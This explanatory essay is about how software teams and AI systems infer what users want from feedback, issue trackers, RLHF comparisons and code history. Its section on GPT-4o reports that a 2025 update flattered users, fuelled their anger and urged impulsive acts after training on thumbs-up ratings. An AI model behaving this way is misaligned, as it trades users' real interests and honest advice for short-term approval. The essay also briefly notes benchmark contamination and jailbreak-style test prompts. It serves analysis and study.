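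Suppose users would report a calendar fault at a rate of 0.1 a day if they couldn't see one another's reports, but 80% of them find the first report and don't file their own. The tracker then gets 0.02 repeats a day, and the estimated wait for a first report is 50 days instead of 10. The error also inflates the estimated number of hidden faults. If faults last 20 days and users have reported 86, the true total is about 100, but the method would estimate about 260.

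This error could also differ in size between groups. Experienced users are probably better at searching, so they would leave fewer duplicates and seem more reluctant to report problems than they are. A popular post that links to a report has the opposite effect, since it can bring in dozens of comments that people would not otherwise have written.

Liu and colleagues made some allowance for incidents that can draw only one report, for example because an official has marked the spot as already reported. They estimated that 66% of New York's tree incidents were of this kind. The allowance suits cases where the first report stops all the others. In a tracker, the first report may stop most people but not those who search for different words, so a rate estimated from the remaining repeats would still be too low.

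A better place to try the method is a channel where users can't see each other's messages, such as support email. A customer who writes about a moved breakfast doesn't know that thirty others have done the same, and staff already group similar messages. A team could also count votes and "me too" comments as repeats, although these take less effort than a report and so measure a different rate.

Reporting delay is easier to measure for software faults than for fallen trees, because a team can often trace a fault to the release that introduced it, as Michael Young did in the Flash case. The time from that release to the first complaint directly measures the delay, so the team doesn't need repeat reports. But this works only for faults that somebody eventually noticed, so it would have missed Go's Xcode problem until somebody noticed it.

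Repeat reports can help a team estimate how many faults it hasn't heard about, but not how many people a single fault affects. The rate of 0.1 reports a day is the total from everyone who encounters the fault, so it could come from 1,000 users who each have a 0.01% chance of writing on a given day, or from 100 users who each have a 0.1% chance. The team would still need usage data or a survey to find out how many travellers the 200 complaints about the time conversion represent.

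## Combining the wishes of people who disagree

Suppose the calendar's team corrected every bias in its record and knew what each of its 100,000 users wanted. Office users would still want event times converted, and travellers would still want some of theirs left unchanged. More evidence wouldn't settle which group the software should suit. In the informed-wish sense, there may be no single "intended behaviour" until somebody decides or picks a rule for deciding.

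A program that learns from many people's choices also needs a rule for combining them, and its designers may pick one without noticing. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) worked out which rule a common training method applies.

### How pooled comparisons become a Borda count

The method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which many chatbot makers use. People compare two answers and pick the better one. A program then gives every answer a score that fits these choices, and the chatbot learns to produce answers with high scores. The usual assumption is that people pick answer a over answer b with probability

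exp(u(a)) ÷ (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b)))

where u is the score. This is the exponential rule from the complaint model, with two options and β set to 1.

The program's data include the answers and the choice, but usually not who made it. Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a choice but is missing from the data, such as the person's identity or the instructions they were following. In their example, a company asks students whether they want its chatbot to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Most of its customers have high incomes and prefer other content, so the chatbot learns to mention the grant less. This helps the majority slightly, but poorer students may never learn how they could afford college.

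Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a program trained on such pooled choices ranks the options by Borda count, a well-known voting rule. An option's Borda count is its average share of wins:

BC(a) = (1 ÷ n) × Σ p(a, b)

Here n is the number of options, p(a, b) is the share of comparisons that a wins against b, and the sum covers every option b. An option counts as winning half the time against itself. Voters usually see the rule as a points system. With three options, each person gives 2 points to their favourite, 1 to the next and 0 to the last, which ranks the options in the same order.

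Suppose 100 people at one company rank three designs for the calendar:

- A converts every event.
- B never converts anything.
- C converts events but lets people pin them to a fixed local time.

The 55 who work mainly in the office rank the options A, C, B, because they fear colleagues will pin shared calls and miss them. The 45 who often travel rank them C, B, A.

| Design | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total |
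|---|---|---|---|
| A | 110 | 0 | 110 |
| B | 0 | 45 | 45 |
| C | 55 | 90 | 145 |

A majority puts A first, and A would beat either of the others by 55 to 45 in a head-to-head vote. But C has the highest Borda count, so the program would give C the highest score.

This happens because the best-fitting scores make each option's total predicted wins across all opponents equal its actual wins. Here the scores are about 0.53 for C, 0 for A and −0.99 for B.

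| Comparison | Actual share | Share the scores predict |
|---|---|---|
| A over C | 55% | 37% |
| A over B | 55% | 73% |
| C over B | 100% | 82% |

All three predictions are wrong, but the totals match. For example, A's two shares add up to 110 in both columns. Someone who looked only at the scores would conclude that 63% of people prefer C to A, when only 45% do.

The result also depends on which options the team lists. Everybody ranks C above B, and these wins put C ahead of A. If the team had not listed B, the program would have compared only A and C, and A would have won.

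The proof requires that the program be trained on unlimited comparisons between randomly drawn pairs, with every pair equally likely, and that it be able to give any option any score. Real training meets none of these conditions exactly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) also cites Dai and Fleisig's point that an election has a fixed list of candidates, whereas a chatbot has a vast range of possible answers and changes as the data comes in. Borda count is therefore a good first guess at what a trained program does, but not an exact description.

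The theorem applies even less directly to an issue tracker, because people who complain compare what they have with what they hoped for, rather than random pairs of designs. But a reader who pools their messages without noting who wrote them is also applying some rule for combining wishes, probably without having chosen it deliberately.

### What comparisons leave out

It isn't clear that C is the wrong choice. A beats every other option head to head, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* treats passing over such an option as a known failure of Borda count. But 45 people rank A last, and nobody ranks C last. To judge between them, the team would want to know how much each person stands to gain or lose, which rankings don't show.

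Siththaranjan and colleagues show how serious this gap is with two imaginary populations. In one, a change is worth 3 to half the people and −1 to the other half, so on average people gain 1. In the other, it is worth 1 to half and −3 to the rest, so on average they lose 1. Both populations split evenly when asked to compare the change with leaving things alone, so no number of these comparisons would let a method tell the populations apart.

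The Borda order matches the order of average benefit when the hidden influences are independent and vary in the same way for every option. This condition is plausible when the hidden influences are careless clicks, but it fails in the Pell Grant case, where one option matters enormously to a minority.

It can also fail when a majority prefers the option with the higher average in every pairwise comparison. In one of their examples, 60% of people value the first option at 10 and the rest value it at 0; 90% value the second at 3 and the rest value it at 1; and everyone values the third at 2. The averages are 6, 2.8 and 2, and majorities agree with that order. But the Borda counts are 0.57, 0.60 and 0.33, so the second option wins.

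People's mistakes can supply some of the missing information. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) point out that someone who always picks the better option reveals only which one is better. If they sometimes confuse options of similar value, how often they do so also shows how far apart the options are. But the method only works if we know in advance how error-prone each person is, so it can't be used on data that doesn't record who made each choice.

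Borda count also gives people a reason to misstate their wishes. If 36 of the 55 office workers pretend to like C least, C's total falls from 145 to 109 and A wins with 110. The travellers can retaliate by pretending that B is their favourite. If all 55 office workers pretend to like C least, A has 110 points, B has 100 and C has 90, so 11 travellers are enough to make B win with 111. The company would then have a design that all 100 people consider worse than C.

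### Learning a distribution of scores

As a remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose giving each option a range of possible scores, with a probability for each, instead of a single number. Designers can take a wide range as a warning that something outside the data changes people's opinion of that option.

For the calendar, a program could give A a score of 10 with probability 0.55 and 0 with probability 0.45, while C always scores 6 and B always scores 3. If it predicts each comparison by drawing a score for both designs and picking the higher, it matches all three shares exactly. The variation in A's score also shows that A is the design people disagree about.

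The researchers tried two versions. One spreads the probability over ten fixed scores. The other describes each option by an average μ and a standard deviation σ, and predicts that a beats b with probability

Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) ÷ √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

where Φ(x) is the chance that a draw from a standard bell curve falls below x.

They tested both versions on comparisons of chatbot answers. Half the choices followed an instruction to prefer the more helpful answer and half an instruction to prefer the less harmful one, and the program had no labels showing which instruction applied. In the bell-curve version, the text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in scores when the data covered only helpfulness, 77% when it covered only harmlessness, and 53% when it mixed the two. The lower figure for the mixed data showed that the method had detected the conflict.

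They then tested the programs on 187 pairs of answers, one safe and one harmful, to prompts meant to trick a chatbot into doing harm. An ordinary program trained on the mixed data scored the harmful answer higher in 25.1% of pairs. The two new versions did so in 30.5% and 32.1%. When the researchers instead ranked each answer by a score near the bottom of its range, one it had only a 1% chance of falling below, the rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4%, but accuracy in judging helpfulness was about two percentage points below the ordinary program's.

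The improvement therefore came from choosing cautiously, which the distributions made possible. This kind of caution gives a great deal of power to whoever likes an option least. It would reject A for the calendar even if 95 people loved A and only five hated it. That may be reasonable for instructions on breaking the law, but it is hard to justify for a calendar setting.

The distributions also don't show how much people care. A score of 100 for A would fit the comparisons just as well as a score of 10, because only the order matters. A team still has to choose how to use the scores, but it can try several rules if it keeps the share of wins for each pair. Copeland's rule, for example, counts how many other options each option beats by a majority, and would choose A.

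### Four rules for ranking requests

Software teams mostly rank requests by simpler rules, often several at once.

| Rule | Whose wishes count | How strength of feeling counts |
|---|---|---|
| Votes | People who have an account, find the request and click | Hardly at all, since each person has one vote |
| Severity first | Anyone the fault harms, once somebody reports it | Only as damage that fits a written definition |
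| Paying customers first | Buyers, roughly in proportion to their spending | Through the money a customer might withdraw |
| Maintainer's judgement | Whoever the maintainers have in mind | As far as it persuades the maintainers |

VS Code's *Automated Issue Triaging* describes an unusually strict use of votes. A bot closes a feature request if it doesn't get 20 upvotes within 60 days. If 2% of the people who want a feature upvote it in that time, about 1,000 people have to want it for the request to stay open. A feature that 300 blind programmers badly need would get about six votes. The threshold also ignores opposition. If 2% of the calendar's 10,000 travellers voted to remove the conversion, their 200 upvotes would easily be enough, however many office users objected. A requester who is short of votes can also ask for them on an unrelated forum. The one safeguard is that the bot leaves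 a request open if it draws 20 comments, and a team member decides.

Other companies combine votes with other evidence. Microsoft's *Behind the scenes of the Visual Studio feedback system* (2025) explains that votes and comments raise a ticket's score, but the team weighs that score against technical difficulty and its own goals, so a high score doesn't guarantee that the team will act on the ticket. *How we prioritize feature requests, bug fixes, and security fixes* says that Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, ranks most bugs by a combination of severity, recent interest and the number of people affected. Atlassian's support engineers add customers' tickets to the bug's entry, so customers who never voted can still influence the ranking.

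Severity rules more explicitly weigh how many people a bug affects against how badly it affects them. Ubuntu's *Bug importance*, written for a widely used version of Linux, ranks a bug High if it has either a severe impact on a small portion of users or a moderate impact on a large portion. A bug with a severe impact on a large portion is ranked Critical. Only members of a particular team can set these ranks.

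Debian, another version of Linux, lets people choose a severity when they file a report, and some have used it to express their feelings. In *Use of 'Severity: grave'*, Ian (1997) reported lowering about half a dozen "grave" bugs to "normal", and asked people not to use the level to convey annoyance or how badly a bug had affected them personally. Ian also raised two bugs to "critical" because they were security holes. But severity is little help with a wish like the traveller's, where the program works as its makers planned. Ubuntu, for example, puts missing functions under "Wishlist", however serious the effects of not having them.

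Some companies put paying customers first. GitLab's *Customer Issues Prioritization Framework* helps staff find the problems whose solution would most help keep and increase yearly subscription income. Avalonia, which makes tools for building apps, gives its enterprise customers' needs the highest priority and considers community requests separately. Red Hat's *Can I get technical support using Jira or Bugzilla* offers response times with paid support, but not for bugs in the company's trackers.

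Giving more weight to customers who pay more keeps a company in business, and spending money is a more convincing sign of need than clicking a button. However, spending also reflects how much money people have. The buyer is also often not the user. An employer that pays for 5,000 calendars may insist on time-zone conversion for every event even if its travelling staff hate it.

Many open-source projects rely on their maintainers' judgement. Hickey argues in *Open Source is Not About You* that using free software doesn't entitle anyone to features or to other people's attention. Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, likewise thinks that the people who do the work should steer the project. Glyph replies in *Who Is Open Source About?* that open source is at least partly about its users, but agrees that volunteers owe nothing to people who rudely demand free work.

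Hickey and Hansson have the better argument about who may decide, since nobody can oblige a volunteer to write a feature. But their argument doesn't settle whose wishes a good decision would take into account, because a maintainer who is entitled to turn the travellers down can still be wrong about what they need.

### People who never reach the tracker

A client who receives an invitation from the calendar may miss a call because of the conversion, without having an account or knowing that a tracker exists. The client is a stakeholder, but has no vote, pays nothing and files no report. Some users also have trouble reporting problems. Larry Aultman, who does US government work, commented under Microsoft's post that sharing code or data from a crash took a huge effort and that filing support tickets was impossible.

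Severity rules can account for harm to people who don't care about the faulty program, if the definitions cover it. Debian's *Information regarding the bug processing system for package maintainers and bug triagers* ranks a bug as "critical" if it breaks unrelated software on the same machine, so harm to these people counts as much as harm to those who do care about the program. Someone still has to notice that the program caused the breakage and report it.

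Chatbot training has also had the opposite problem of counting the preferences of people who may not use the chatbot. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, reviewed 95 papers on steering language models with human feedback. Almost all of the recent work on training large models used crowdworkers, whom researchers pay to do small tasks online. In at least 13 papers, the researchers did some of the work themselves, such as writing example requests or judging results. Much of this work also assumed that preferences were stable and shared by everyone, in which case it would hardly matter whom the researchers asked.

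### Two decisions about GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice had to reverse a decision about GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the first case. The company had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off, but the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it, so OpenAI went ahead and finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025.

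The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the earlier version on Monday. It later described the release as "the wrong call".

A rating shows whether someone liked an answer when they read it. People may enjoy hearing that their business plan is brilliant and still want an adviser who would point out its flaws. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's flattery to too much attention to short-term feedback. The company's published guidelines already discouraged flattery, so users' approval favoured behaviour that conflicted with the guidelines and probably with what many users would have wanted on reflection.

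The ratings may not have caused most of the problem. The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, and OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no figures for the effect of each change. User feedback also helped OpenAI recognise the problem within two days. The mistake was to treat approval of single answers as approval of the model's overall manner.

Approval also means different things depending on who gives it. Liu and colleagues scored the quality of users' requests in two collections of chatbot conversations, WildChat and LMSYS. In WildChat, the requests that drew praise had the highest average score, perhaps because users were pleased to get good answers to difficult questions. In LMSYS, the requests that drew praise had the lowest average score, and many of the users who gave it were trying to break the chatbot's safety rules. A program that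 pools praise from both collections can't distinguish the two kinds.

In the second case, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, then restored it for paying subscribers after a strong protest (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026). OpenAI (2026) attributes the return to feedback from "a subset" of users on two paid plans, who needed more time to move creative work to another model and preferred GPT-4o's warmth. In January 2026 the company announced that it would retire the model. It had tried to build the qualities people missed into newer models, and only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* confirms that the company removed the model from ChatGPT on 13 February, though developers could still use it in their own programs.

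ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the flattery episode, so even 0.1% of them would be 500,000 people. Only paying subscribers could select a model, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026), so the share would be higher among people who had a choice. If OpenAI's figure covers all users, and 5% of them could choose, 2% of those who could choose were choosing GPT-4o.

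The percentage gives a rough idea of how many people would lose something, but not how much it would matter to them. Some cared enough to start making replacements, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*. The protest showed strong feeling, but not how many people shared it. OpenAI gave more weight to the protest in August and to the percentage six months later. It also favoured paying customers by not restoring the model for people on the free plan.

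Users' strong feelings about losing GPT-4o didn't show that the model was good for them. The Decoder notes that GPT-4o was known for a people-pleasing style and that some users had grown attached to it. Part of what they wanted back may have been a milder form of the flattery that OpenAI had treated as a fault. But the version they missed was not the April update that OpenAI had withdrawn, and wanting to finish creative work with a familiar tool is an ordinary reason to object.

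### Whether strong feeling should count for more

The best argument for giving strong feelings extra weight is that everyone can gain from it. Suppose a program's users fall into three equal groups, and the team is considering three features. Each feature is worth 10 to every member of a different group and −2 to everyone else, because it clutters the screen. If users vote on each feature separately, two of the three groups reject each one, and nobody gains. A team that adds up gains and losses would build all three, leaving everyone better off by 10 − 2 − 2 = 6. That team would also mention the Pell Grant, and would not let a small group lose every vote merely because it is small.

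The best argument against this is that the team can't see these values and has to rely on what people say. People who want a feature have a reason to claim that it is worth 10, and they learn to complain loudly if the loudest complaints get results. If each feature is really worth only 1 to its own group, the team builds all three because of false claims, and everyone ends up 3 worse off (1 − 2 − 2). Even honest reports are hard to compare, because one person calls a misplaced button a disaster and another shrugs off a missed meeting. Siththaranjan and colleagues add that it could be quite dangerous to serve whoever has the most extreme preferences.

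Greater harm justifies extra weight, but the strength of a complaint is an unreliable measure of harm. A team should therefore give extra weight to losses it can check, such as missed meetings, lost data or days of rework, and treat angry language as a reason to look for them. It can also discourage exaggeration by giving each user ten points to divide among all open requests, so that a traveller who puts all ten on pinned events has none left for anything else. The points system still favours users who take part, and checking losses takes time that a volunteer project may not have.

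Asking people why they feel strongly can remove the conflict. The 55 office workers preferred A to C because they feared that colleagues would pin shared calls. If the calendar let people pin only events with no other guests, the travellers could keep breakfast at 09:00 and the office workers would lose nothing they had mentioned. This fourth design could not have come from the majority vote or the Borda count, because both used only people's rankings of the first three.

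## How well AI coding agents recover intent from old records

Suppose the calendar's owners ask a coding agent to "let people pin events to a local time". The request leaves out whether guests should also see the pinned time, what should happen to existing events, and why the team once turned down a similar idea. The agent has to work these out from the code, the tracker and years of commits, or guess.

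Agents often face this problem because they now write so much code. *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (Jiang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's figure that AI generated 75% of its new code in April 2026. In SWE-chat, a collection of 13,000 real sessions with coding agents, agents wrote virtually all the code that went into the project in 37% of sessions (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *FEATUREARC*). *Knowledge-Based Pull Requests* (Zhang and Sun, 2026) cites a count of about 6,000 sessions from the same collection, which found that users pushed back against the agent's output in 44% of turns. Some of that pushback must concern programming errors, but some probably came because the agent had misread what the user wanted.

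In *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 133 studies of AI systems that try to resolve issue reports without human help. They point out that the constraints on a change are scattered across code, tests, documentation, discussions and development history. Most systems rely mainly on existing code and programming tools, though a growing number also use a project's history.

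### SWE-bench as a test of inferred intent

SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks released in 2023, can test how well agents infer what maintainers want. Each task starts from a report that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects resolved. The agent gets the report and the code from before the fix, but not the developers' fix, their discussion of it or their tests. Its answer counts as correct if it passes the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, as well as older tests for behaviour that should not change.

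The hidden tests serve as a proxy for what the maintainers wanted. They are a more direct check than most in requirements mining, where researchers compare a program's interpretation of a text with an annotator's. But a fix includes many details that nobody cares about, such as function names, and its tests may check those too.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an issue from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user noticed that a function accepted a "copy" setting but ignored it, and asked whether they were missing something. An agent first has to decide whether the function is meant to ignore the setting. If not, the obvious fix is to make the setting work. The developers instead left the setting without effect and added a warning that they would remove it in a later version. The hidden test required the exact wording of that warning, which the developers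 had settled in a discussion the agent couldn't read.

OpenAI had 93 Python developers check 1,699 of the tasks to find out how common such cases were. Three people rated each task. They flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. In all, OpenAI discarded 68.3% of the tasks.

These shares are probably too high, because an objection from one of the three reviewers was enough to discard a task. If each reviewer wrongly flagged one sound task in ten, independently of the others, this rule would discard 27% of the sound tasks (1 − 0.9³). OpenAI accepted that risk to be confident about the tasks it kept.

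SWE-bench Verified is a 500-task subset of SWE-bench. GPT-4o's best score rose from 16% on the original set to 33.2% on the subset. The subset has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so many of the earlier failures were due to badly specified tasks and not the model's ability.

### Why OpenAI abandoned the Verified version

Eighteen months later, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this set as well. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: flawed tasks and models that had already seen the answers.

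OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, which is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the full set of 500. The true share may be higher, because nobody checked the tasks that o3 solved reliably.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details specific to the developers' own solution. For example, a user of pylint, a program that checks Python code, wanted its diagrams to show the types that programmers had written in their code. The hidden tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the user's report. Any solution without a function of that name failed before the tests checked any diagrams.

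In another 18.8%, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, the developers of SymPy, a mathematics library, had resolved three reports with one change. The task included the text of only one report, but the tests covered all three, so models often fixed the fault described but still failed.

An agent better at reading old records would have had some chance with SymPy, since the other two reports were in the project's tracker. But even if it had found them, it would have had little reason to think its task included them. In the pylint case, the report contained no hint of the required name.

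The second reason was that models had seen some of the tasks and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One came from Django, a framework for building websites, and its tests required a setting called "edit_only" that the report did not explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the detail that Django had added this setting around version 4.1. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce the developers' fixes or specific details of the tasks. A model may therefore give a correct answer only because it was trained on the maintainers' solution.

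Tests can also be too lenient. *UTBoost* (2025) found that 26 of the 500 tasks had tests too weak to check a solution properly. Weak tests and memorisation could therefore make scores on the set too high, although strict tests could also make them too low.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's 731 public tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one broken task that called for a single space when the hidden test expected two. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports a separate audit that judged 15–24% of tasks unsolvable, and criticizes such tasks for testing whether a model can guess what maintainers had in mind.

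OpenAI explains that developers wrote the original reports and fixes for one another, often during long exchanges, so the description, code and tests don't always match. We may therefore learn more about old reports from the audits than about agents from the scores. Experienced engineers compared each report with its fix and concluded that, in many cases, nobody could have worked out from the report what the tests would require. The missing information was often a trivial detail, but in cases like scikit-learn's it was what the software should do.

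### Guessing the next request

A report may also be only the first of several requests. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureLoop, a set of 61 tasks in which a user asks for something, tries the result and then asks for more. In a task based on the drawing program Excalidraw, the user first gets a menu for creating connected shapes, then asks for the connecting lines to follow when someone drags a shape.

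The researchers also examined whether an agent could have predicted later requirements. For each of 147 such requirements, an annotator first read only what the agent would have known at that point and wrote down up to three likely next steps. The annotator then saw the actual requirement and judged how well the earlier information supported it.

| What the earlier information supported | Later requirements | Share |
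|---|---|---|
| The general direction | 42 | 28.6% |
| The exact behaviour as well, with little risk in building it early (included in the 42) | 16 | 10.9% |
| Only a weak hint | 20 | 13.6% |
| Too little, because the requirement depended on new information | 85 | 57.8% |

An agent that built everything whose direction it could foresee would have had firm support for the details in 16 of 42 cases, and would have had to invent them in most of the others. The calendar's agent might correctly guess that travellers will want pins, but have no evidence about whether a pin should apply to guests. Some guesses are also harder to undo than others. The annotators thought that building early was high-risk for 40 of the 147 requirements, for example because it would fix a default or a file format that other things depend on.

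The 12 models that Feng and colleagues tested rarely met a requirement before the user asked for it. In runs where the user also reported failures, they did so in 24.6% of cases where earlier information supported the exact behaviour, 1.7% where it supported only the direction, and 0.1% where the requirement depended on new information. Agents could do better on the first kind, since a careful reader would often have included those requirements from the start. For the other two, waiting for the user is usually better.

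Agents often failed even when they didn't have to guess what the user wanted. When the user gave the complete specification at the outset, models finished 40.3% of the tasks. They finished 51.6% when the requests came one at a time, and 64.1% when the user also reported failures. The staged versions gave agents more turns to work in, which may explain part of the difference.

The audit has some weaknesses. Coding agents produced the first labels, and although one of the researchers reviewed all 147, only 65 of the final labels carried high confidence. The later requests also came partly from the researchers, who started each task from at least two public reports and extended it in ways that suited the project. Real users' requests might therefore be more or less predictable.

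Agents also have trouble recognising their own mistakes. Wang, Wu and colleagues took 73 features from the histories of real projects and had ten agents build them in stages, with an explicit specification for each stage. Agents passed the first stage 62.7% of the time but got the whole feature working only 28.5% of the time. In 94.9% of the stages that followed a failed one, the agent never noticed the earlier error. Someone who later reads the code may take such an error for a deliberate choice, especially if several later changes build on it.

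### When an old request stops counting

In FeatureLoop, every requirement stays in force until the end of the task. Real requests can lapse, and an agent that searches ten years of records will find many that no longer apply.

A later request may replace an earlier one. Suppose a traveller asked in 2018 for the calendar to stop converting all events, and in 2021 asked for pinned events instead. The second request probably replaces the first, because the same person is writing about the same problem. If an office user had written in 2021 to defend the conversion, the two users would disagree. An agent that always followed the newest message would let the last person to write overrule everyone else.

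The conditions behind a request may also change. For example, a new version of Android might fix the fault that made OkHttp's developers drop a network feature. Someone who knows the reason for a decision can check whether it still applies, but with only the date they have to rely on averages. If one reason in ten lapsed each year, about 53% of six-year-old requests would still hold (0.9⁶).

The hardest cases are those where the product has changed what people want. Excalidraw's users had no reason to want lines that follow a shape until they could draw connected shapes. Office users who once feared pinned events might have got used to them after five years, or might have given up complaining. Some GPT-4o users grew attached to its manner, which they could not have asked for before they experienced it.

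The people who hold the later wish have tried the product, and their wish is better evidence of what people want on reflection if they know the alternative and could still choose it. For example, an office user who has worked with both pinned and converted events and still prefers conversion knows the drawbacks of each. But someone who never found the pins may prefer conversion only because it is familiar.

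### Chronos: keeping a decision with its reason

If old decisions depend on conditions, an agent needs to find the two together. Yin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos Enables Code Agents to Reason over Software Evolution*, built a system that does this with pull requests. A language model reads each merged pull request, including its discussion and code, and writes a card with four fields:

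- Summary gives the task and how the developers solved it.
- Signals lists 12 to 20 search cues, such as symptoms and the parts of the program involved.
- Motivation explains why the earlier state of the software was inadequate.
- Solution describes the change, with short code examples and pitfalls.

The motivation on a card about the calendar's conversion might be "colleagues in different cities were missing calls". An agent working on pins could then see that this reason applies to shared calls but not to a breakfast eaten alone.

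Chronos first finds up to five cards whose summaries resemble the agent's task. It then follows links from those to other changes, because a relevant change may have a very different description. The links connect changes that, for instance, edited the same files, cite each other or had the same reviewers. Each linked change gets a score:

score = a × exp(−h ÷ 3) × (1 + Σw)

Here a is the similarity between the task and the card where the search began, h is the number of links followed, and Σw is the sum of their weights. Suppose a is 0.8. If two changes share 70% of their files, the link between them has a weight of 1.2, and following it gives a score of 1.26. A link based only on a shared project milestone has a weight of 0.3 and gives a score of 0.75. Following two links of weight 1.2 gives 1.40, so a change two steps away can outrank a direct neighbour. The agent sees short versions of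 up to ten cards and opens the ones that seem useful.

In the full system, two agents with different instructions each write a solution, and a third uses the same cards to choose between them. Yin and colleagues compared it with SWE-Agent, an existing coding agent:

| Test | SWE-Agent | With Chronos |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, average of six models | 69.2% | 72.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, MiniMax M2.5 | 76.4% | 79.8% |
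| SWE-Bench Pro, MiniMax M2.5 | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| FEA-Bench Lite (new features), MiniMax M2.5 | 41.0% | 43.5% |

Scores rose for all six models, but it isn't clear how much of the gain came from history. With MiniMax on the Verified set, the full system solved 17 more of the 500 tasks than SWE-Agent, but it had two attempts at each task and SWE-Agent had one. When only one of the system's two agents was used, the gain fell to ten tasks or seven, depending on the agent, and those agents also had new instructions. Testing the new instructions and the second attempt without history would have separated these effects, but Yin and colleagues did not do this.

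A version of the system that searched only by similarity, without following the links, solved just four fewer tasks than the full system, though that version ran once. The links had a clearer effect on what the agents had to read. Two members of the research team judged the cards retrieved for 100 tasks and found that an average of 2.87 out of ten were useful with the links, compared with 1.24 without them.

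Chronos's design also limits what an agent can learn about intent. It covers only merged changes, so a request that the team refused has no card of its own. The instructions for writing cards exclude version numbers, which makes the text easier to reuse but can hide when a condition applied. A card about the Android fault, for example, might explain the problem well but omit the affected version. Nobody checked whether the stated motivations were accurate, and Argus, which does a similar job, sometimes supplied reasons that the developers never gave. Yin and colleagues tell their agents to compare each card with the current code, which should catch some decisions that no longer apply but can't reveal that a reason was wrong from the start.

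### What agents do with a history of changes

Jiang and colleagues tested more directly whether agents benefit from history. Coding agents often produce one large change that serves several purposes. The researchers' program, RucTangle, splits such a change into a series of smaller commits, a process called commit untangling. Each commit has a message about its purpose, and RucTangle checks that the software still runs after each one.

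They collected 453 changes by coding agents that had caused previously passing tests to fail. They asked other agents to repair the damage, with or without the untangled history. Agents given the history were also told which commit had probably caused the failure. A repair counted as successful if it fixed all the failing tests without breaking any others.

| Repairing model | Success without history | Success with history |
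|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 50.0% | 48.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.3% | 61.3% |

The first two models made three attempts at each of the 453 repairs, while the others made one at each of 150, so the smaller differences in the lower rows may be due to chance. The three models with the lowest scores gained the most from the history. All six fixed the original failures more often when they had it, but five also broke other things more often. GPT-6-Luna broke something new in 43.3% of its attempts with the history, up from 34.0% without it.

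Individual attempts show how a commit message can help. In one project, an agent had added a step to mark part of a file as processed, but the step also erased the contents before the program had read them. Without the history, an agent repairing the code removed the step, which fixed the failing test but broke three others. When given the history, the agent learned from the commit message why the step was there, so it kept the step and moved it to run after the program had read the contents.

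A wrong message can do the opposite. In another project, an agent had deleted code that added line breaks to a program's help text, which broke eight tests. RucTangle's message called the line breaks "redundant" because other parts of the program supposedly handled them. A repairing agent found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it, but kept going back to the message and questioned whether the tests were wrong. It ran out of steps without changing anything. In a second attempt, the same model raised similar doubts but restored the code, and all eight tests passed.

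RucTangle's messages are themselves guesses about intent, because a language model wrote them after the fact from another agent's code. A message that a developer writes at the time is likely to be better informed, though it can be wrong too. The agents received the messages, the smaller commits and the suspected cause together, so the experiment can't show how much the messages contributed. Zhang and Sun also cite a finding by Gloaguen and colleagues that giving agents files of standing instructions can lower their success rate, even when the agents follow them.

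### Asking instead of inferring

When the record leaves a point open, an agent can ask the person who gave it the task. Each question takes that person's time, so the agent should ask only if guessing would cause more trouble on average. Suppose the calendar's agent is 90% sure that a pin should not apply to guests, and a question causes the user 1 unit of trouble. If a wrong guess would cause 5 units of trouble to fix, guessing causes 0.5 units on average (0.1 × 5), and the agent should go ahead. If a wrong guess would move a thousand people's meetings and cause 100 units, guessing causes 10 on average, and the agent should ask. This assumes that the user's answer would settle the matter and that the agent is right nine times out of ten when it is 90% sure.

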